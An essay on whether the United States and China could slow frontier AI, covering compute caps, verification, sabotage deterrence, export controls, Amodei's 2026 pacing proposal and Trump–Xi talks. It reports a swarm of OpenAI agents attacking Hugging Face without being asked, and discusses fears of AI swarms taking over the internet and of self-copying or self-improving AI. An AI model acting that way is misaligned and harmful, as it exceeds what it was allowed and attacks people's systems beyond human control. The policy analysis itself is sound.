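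Even a loose cap would weaken as training came to need less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, developers would be able to train a model as capable as Grok 4 under a cap of 10²⁶ operations after about 18 months, and under MIRI's limit after less than six years. MIRI would therefore ban research as well. But a research ban is the hardest part of the treaty to check, because a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new method. Baker and colleagues conclude that no fixed limit can keep an ability out of reach forever, but that verification could give people time to prepare defences.

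Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, can make a model more capable than its operation count suggests. MIRI's draft counts the operations that adjust the model's parameters but leaves out the work the stronger model did to produce those answers. Inspectors could refuse to approve distillation in the larger runs, but they wouldn't see the smaller ones.

Open-weight models are a more lasting problem, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and had published many of them. The draft would let people continue to use these models. It forbids large modifications, but 16 unregistered H100s could reach the limit for further training in about ten weeks. A limit has to take effect before anyone publishes a dangerous model, because after that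 governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be much more intrusive.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued against restrictions in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He said that keeping models closed wouldn't keep them from China, because its spies could steal a model that fits on a thumb drive. Start-ups, universities and small businesses, he said, would lose access. After DeepSeek released R1, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said people were wrong to see it as China overtaking America, because DeepSeek had built on open research and software, including Meta's, and anyone could now build on DeepSeek's work.

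Meta later became less committed to openness. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about which models it released openly. His original argument is still a good one against relying on secrecy, but it is weaker against a cap on training, because spies can't steal a model that nobody has built.

### Missiles and germs

Nuclear arms control is the most encouraging precedent. The START treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the treaty's first few years. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each country could watch the gates of the other's former missile factories for up to 13 years, weighing and sometimes X-raying any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. The International Atomic Energy Agency now monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras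 and 23,000 seals. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the agency's methods with what AI would need.

Inspectors at the missile factories could work from outside, because a missile is recognisable by its size and weight. A data centre's power use and network traffic give outsiders only clues about what it is computing, so AI inspectors would need instruments or people inside. Negotiators can partly make up for this by choosing rules they can check. The 1963 nuclear test ban, for example, left out underground tests because they were hard to detect, and an AI agreement could similarly leave out small training runs.

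But inspections don't stop a country from leaving a treaty. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The United States left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, shows how a country can violate a treaty that has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow didn't admit to the programme until 1992. The Soviet leadership had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, a suspicion that inspections could have reduced.

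The nuclear precedent supports a cap on large training runs much better than it supports MIRI's proposed ban on research into algorithms. Large training runs, like missiles, need equipment that is expensive, scarce and hard to hide. Research into algorithms is harder to detect because, as with biological weapons, a small team can do forbidden work in an ordinary-looking building.

### Deterrence by sabotage

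Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a kind of enforcement to arise without a treaty. If one superpower came close to superintelligence, its rival would fear either domination or an AI that nobody could control, and would try to sabotage the project before it succeeded. A government that expected this would have less reason to start. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

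The rival would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as hacking a training run so that the finished model performs badly. It could then move to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally to missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the target could do little to protect itself. Building a giant data centre underground would take three to five times as long, and hackers or disloyal staff could still get in. They expect the standoff to delay superintelligence and give both countries a reason to accept inspections, but they call a voluntary moratorium without verification toothless.

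The main objection is that neither country can see clearly enough what the other is doing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American spies seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistaking it for a superintelligence project. That mistake could lead to an unnecessary attack and then retaliation. If the spies missed a real breakthrough, deterrence would fail. A government that thought its rival was about to attack might also strike first.

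MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that sabotage might only delay a project, since developers can return to a saved copy of the model. It also argues that the route to inspections is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't see. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if developers learned to resist hacking and other sabotage, only missiles would be left as a threat.

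Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They want governments to reduce them by agreeing on what would provoke sabotage and how it would escalate. They don't think the triggers have to be exact. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tested them. Hendrycks and Khoja say most forecasts allow months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They need only a delay, because they intend MAIM to last only until better verification can replace it.

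They are right that governments would spy on and might attack a superintelligence project whether or not anyone had named this behaviour. But that doesn't make the attacks safer, and their reply depends on the same inspections that a treaty would need. Conversely, MIRI's treaty relies as a last resort on a strike on data centres, which would mean attacking a nuclear power if China or the United States were the violator. Both plans look more convincing as ways to stop smaller countries.

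### What export controls do to a slowdown

American export controls already limit Chinese training without China's consent. If they widen the American lead, the United States can slow down on its own for longer before China catches up. Dario Amodei has asked for both tighter controls and a slower pace.

Until recently, US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best Nvidia chips but not from renting them in other countries, as TechSpot explains in *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports to data centres that supply "significant volumes" of computing to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese firms get more than a third of their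 compute from abroad, so the rule could matter a great deal, although it can't recover chips that have already shipped.

The department has been more relaxed about some direct sales. In January 2026 it began considering exports to China of up to half as many Nvidia H200s, an older but still powerful chip, as are sold to American customers. The head of export controls later pressed his staff to approve these sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The government would be unlikely to do this if it were trying to build a lead over China so that it could later slow down.

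The controls also make a joint slowdown harder. Beijing sees them as an attempt to contain China and has sought relief from them in return for AI talks. Hindustan Times reported in *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) that the November rule came out the week Trump was due to visit China, and that American officials prepared for a Chinese response.

US export controls on chips could also make verification harder. They give China a reason to build its own chip industry, outside the narrow supply chain that makes chips easy to count. An accurate register of China's chips would also have to include hundreds of thousands of smuggled ones, which their owners have good reason to hide.

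But the export controls give Washington something to offer. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could confirm how buyers used exported chips, the United States could replace some blanket bans with narrower rules and sell more. By trading chips for inspections, the United States would give up part of its lead but learn more about what China was training, which would make it less risky for either country to slow down.

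## What the two governments and the AI companies have said and done

Trading chips for inspections would require both the US and China to be willing to negotiate about AI. By the end of 2025, they had held one formal round of talks on the subject and issued one substantive statement.

At talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, American officials raised concerns about its misuse, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions. That November in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement did not require either country to give up anything it was building, and neither offered the other a way to verify compliance.

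The second Trump administration was less interested in safety diplomacy. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed a joint declaration on AI and the United States refused. In July the White House published its plan to win the AI race, which included a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai.

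### Amodei's essay

In the summer of 2026, calls to slow down came from inside the American companies. In June, Anthropic called for developers to slow or suspend their work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). In late July, Sam Altman of OpenAI said developers might have to slow down voluntarily, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help pace the automation of AI research. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

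Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) four days later. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

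He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need the government's help, because competitors who agree to hold back can break antitrust law.
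3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified.

Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting training. His plan is closer to longer testing than to a ban on superintelligence research, although its second step could go further, depending on the limits the companies chose.

Amodei also wrote that the democracies should slow down without China by no more than the American lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). To protect that lead, he wanted Washington to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to stop smuggling, unauthorised distillation and the renting of data centres abroad.

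Amodei had changed his position. In January he had called a slowdown fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA*. By September he was treating the same rivalry as a limit on how much the United States could slow down.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger, but the measured American lead is only four to nine months. Even if China needed longer than that to catch up, a two-year delay would almost certainly require either a much longer lead or an agreement with China. Amodei wants both, although the chip restrictions he supports would make an agreement harder.

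In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains which capabilities China would have to lead in, or by how much, to endanger anyone. He also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI might escape human control and then assuming that Chinese AI would obey Beijing. The first criticism is fair, but the second is weaker because Amodei says that Chinese projects would run the same risk of losing control, and that China could dominate democracies militarily if it avoided that risk.

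### The other company heads

Three of Amodei's main rivals backed him within a day, according to the timeline in Mok (2026), *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

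Their earlier remarks about China had differed a good deal. Altman wrote in 2024 that the world had to choose between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarian governments, with no third option. Musk said in 2023 that he had warned officials in Beijing that a superintelligence could end up running China instead of the Communist Party. Hassabis's position changed the least, because he had already said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined.

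Mok doesn't dismiss their sincerity but points out that they also had competitive, financial and political interests. A shared limit would spare each company the disadvantage of slowing down alone. Those interests are a reason to want outside evaluators, but they don't make the proposal a bad one. The endorsements also required little of the four men. Only Amodei had committed his company to anything new that day, and letting evaluators in doesn't by itself slow anything down.

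In November he returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then, and he proposed legislation that would include speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Although he is the most prominent advocate of a slowdown, he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

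### Two refusals

In response, Trump repeated from his golf resort in Ireland that winning was what mattered, and said that "negative forces" were predicting things that wouldn't happen (Duster 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). On 14 September he wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it (Chitwood 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*).

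Chinese officials and commentators criticized Amodei's essay. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States wanted technological hegemony, in remarks carried by the Global Times, a state newspaper. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, told the newspaper that Amodei admitted he would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

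Xiang objects to the terms, which Washington could change. Nobody had offered Beijing a slowdown that applied equally to both countries, so the reaction is poor evidence of how China would respond to one.

Trump cites China when he objects to a slowdown, but he also seems to think the danger from AI is small. As long as he believes that, a Chinese promise to slow down wouldn't change his mind, so US–China tensions alone don't explain his refusal.

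Trump did accept some precautions. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves. Amodei said the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators, so the White House had accepted something like the first part of his plan but rejected the plan's overall purpose.

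Congress was divided over AI that month and had not acted, so it offered no alternative (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi came to Washington less than two weeks after the essay. In talks beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on setting up a way for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents, and the American side proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security.

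After the leaders met on 24 September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. It also said that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" therefore covers AI as a whole, and its name doesn't imply negotiations over AI far beyond human ability. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

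Beijing made no immediate comment on the American announcement. The next day both governments confirmed the incident channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

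The channel could still be useful. If an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, a quick call might stop the victim's government from treating it as deliberate. But the White House hadn't defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A government that had just lost control of an important system might prefer to keep quiet about it.

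Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, quickly set limits on the dialogue. He supported diplomacy but said it must not drift towards global governance, and he rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Taken literally, his position leaves room for a bargain between the two countries, since neither would have to hand power to an international body, but there is no sign that he meant to invite such a bargain. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) listed competition over technology among the questions the summit left unresolved.

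Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same week as the new American chip restrictions. Xi again urged that AI stay under human control, and Trump again opposed global rules. The two reportedly accepted that humans should be involved in major military decisions. That would extend the Biden–Xi statement beyond nuclear weapons, but it concerns how armed forces use AI, not how fast laboratories train models.

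Nothing agreed in Washington or Shenzhen limits AI development or requires any company in either country to delay a model, cap a training run or give up a line of research.

### How far China's words go

Chinese officials have spoken for several years about losing control of AI. At the UN Security Council in 2023, China's ambassador said that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that nobody can accelerate with confidence without working brakes. An official safety framework from 2024 lists the possibility of AI copying itself, seeking power and competing with humans for control.

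Such statements are easy to make, and calling for human control also lets Beijing look more responsible than Washington. China's rules for its own companies are better evidence, because they restrict firms that Beijing wants to succeed. Since 2023, providers of public chatbots that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. But much of the testing is for forbidden political content, and the 2023 rules exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a laboratory could train a very dangerous model without falling under them if it didn't release the model.

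The proposed World AI Cooperation Organisation also has little to do with the pace of AI development. Li Qiang presented it as a way to coordinate rules and share AI with poorer countries, which would tend to spread the technology faster. The proposal does show that Beijing favours international institutions more than Washington does, though this one would be based in Shanghai.

Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In March 2024 a group that included Xue Lan and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao met Western researchers in Beijing and agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Xue, a senior adviser in Beijing, has more recently warned against models that continuously improve themselves without people. Amodei, who heads a prominent American AI company, has separately proposed a speed limit aimed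 at much the same danger.

That makes uncontrolled self-improvement a more promising subject for the dialogue than a general slowdown. But a limit on it would be hard to verify, like any limit on research into algorithms.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed commitments to test their models for dangers and maintain safety teams. Zhipu had already joined Western companies in Seoul that May in promising not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below a set threshold. But when the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, graded companies' safety practices in late 2025, all three Chinese developers it assessed scored a D or lower, as did xAI and Meta.

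Shultz complains that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China don't care about losing control of AI. The record supports Shultz on scientists and officials, but less so on companies. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. The state's own plans are still mainly industrial, so Beijing might accept limits on superintelligence research that didn't interfere with those plans.

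### Campaigners, voters and other countries

PauseAI, a grassroots campaign for a pause, asks for an international treaty that China would also have to sign. It argues that a government so concerned with control has even more reason than others to fear AI that nobody can control, and that China would want a treaty if it could be sure that others would stop too. That assurance depends on verification that is not ready yet. PauseAI also cites Chinese rules on chatbots as an encouraging sign, but they are weak evidence of support for a pause because they contain little about training.

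Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, thinks a slowdown could start without a treaty. He thinks each government should forbid its own companies to build AI they can't control, simply to protect itself. The two countries would then share an interest in stopping everyone else from building it. His plan requires less trust than PauseAI's, but both governments would first have to believe in the danger, and Trump doesn't appear to.

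In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, were among the signatories. Their support shows that well-known Chinese scientists can openly back such a ban, but it doesn't show that the Chinese government would.

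American voters seem more cautious than their president. In a 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. When asked a question that mentioned China, 50% of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a very powerful system, and 23% wanted it to outpace China.

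Gallup, which has no such agenda, found something similar in 2025. 80% of Americans wanted rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. But 79% also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people evidently want both, and Gallup didn't ask which they would give up if safety rules let China take the lead. Support for a slowdown would probably be firmer if China joined it. Both polls were taken before the events of 2026.

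Other governments have had little success in persuading the United States and China to join international efforts to govern AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue, neither of which can restrict development. A month later Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. In November 2026 neither the United States nor China joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States had also refused to sign the 2025 Paris declaration, but China had signed it.
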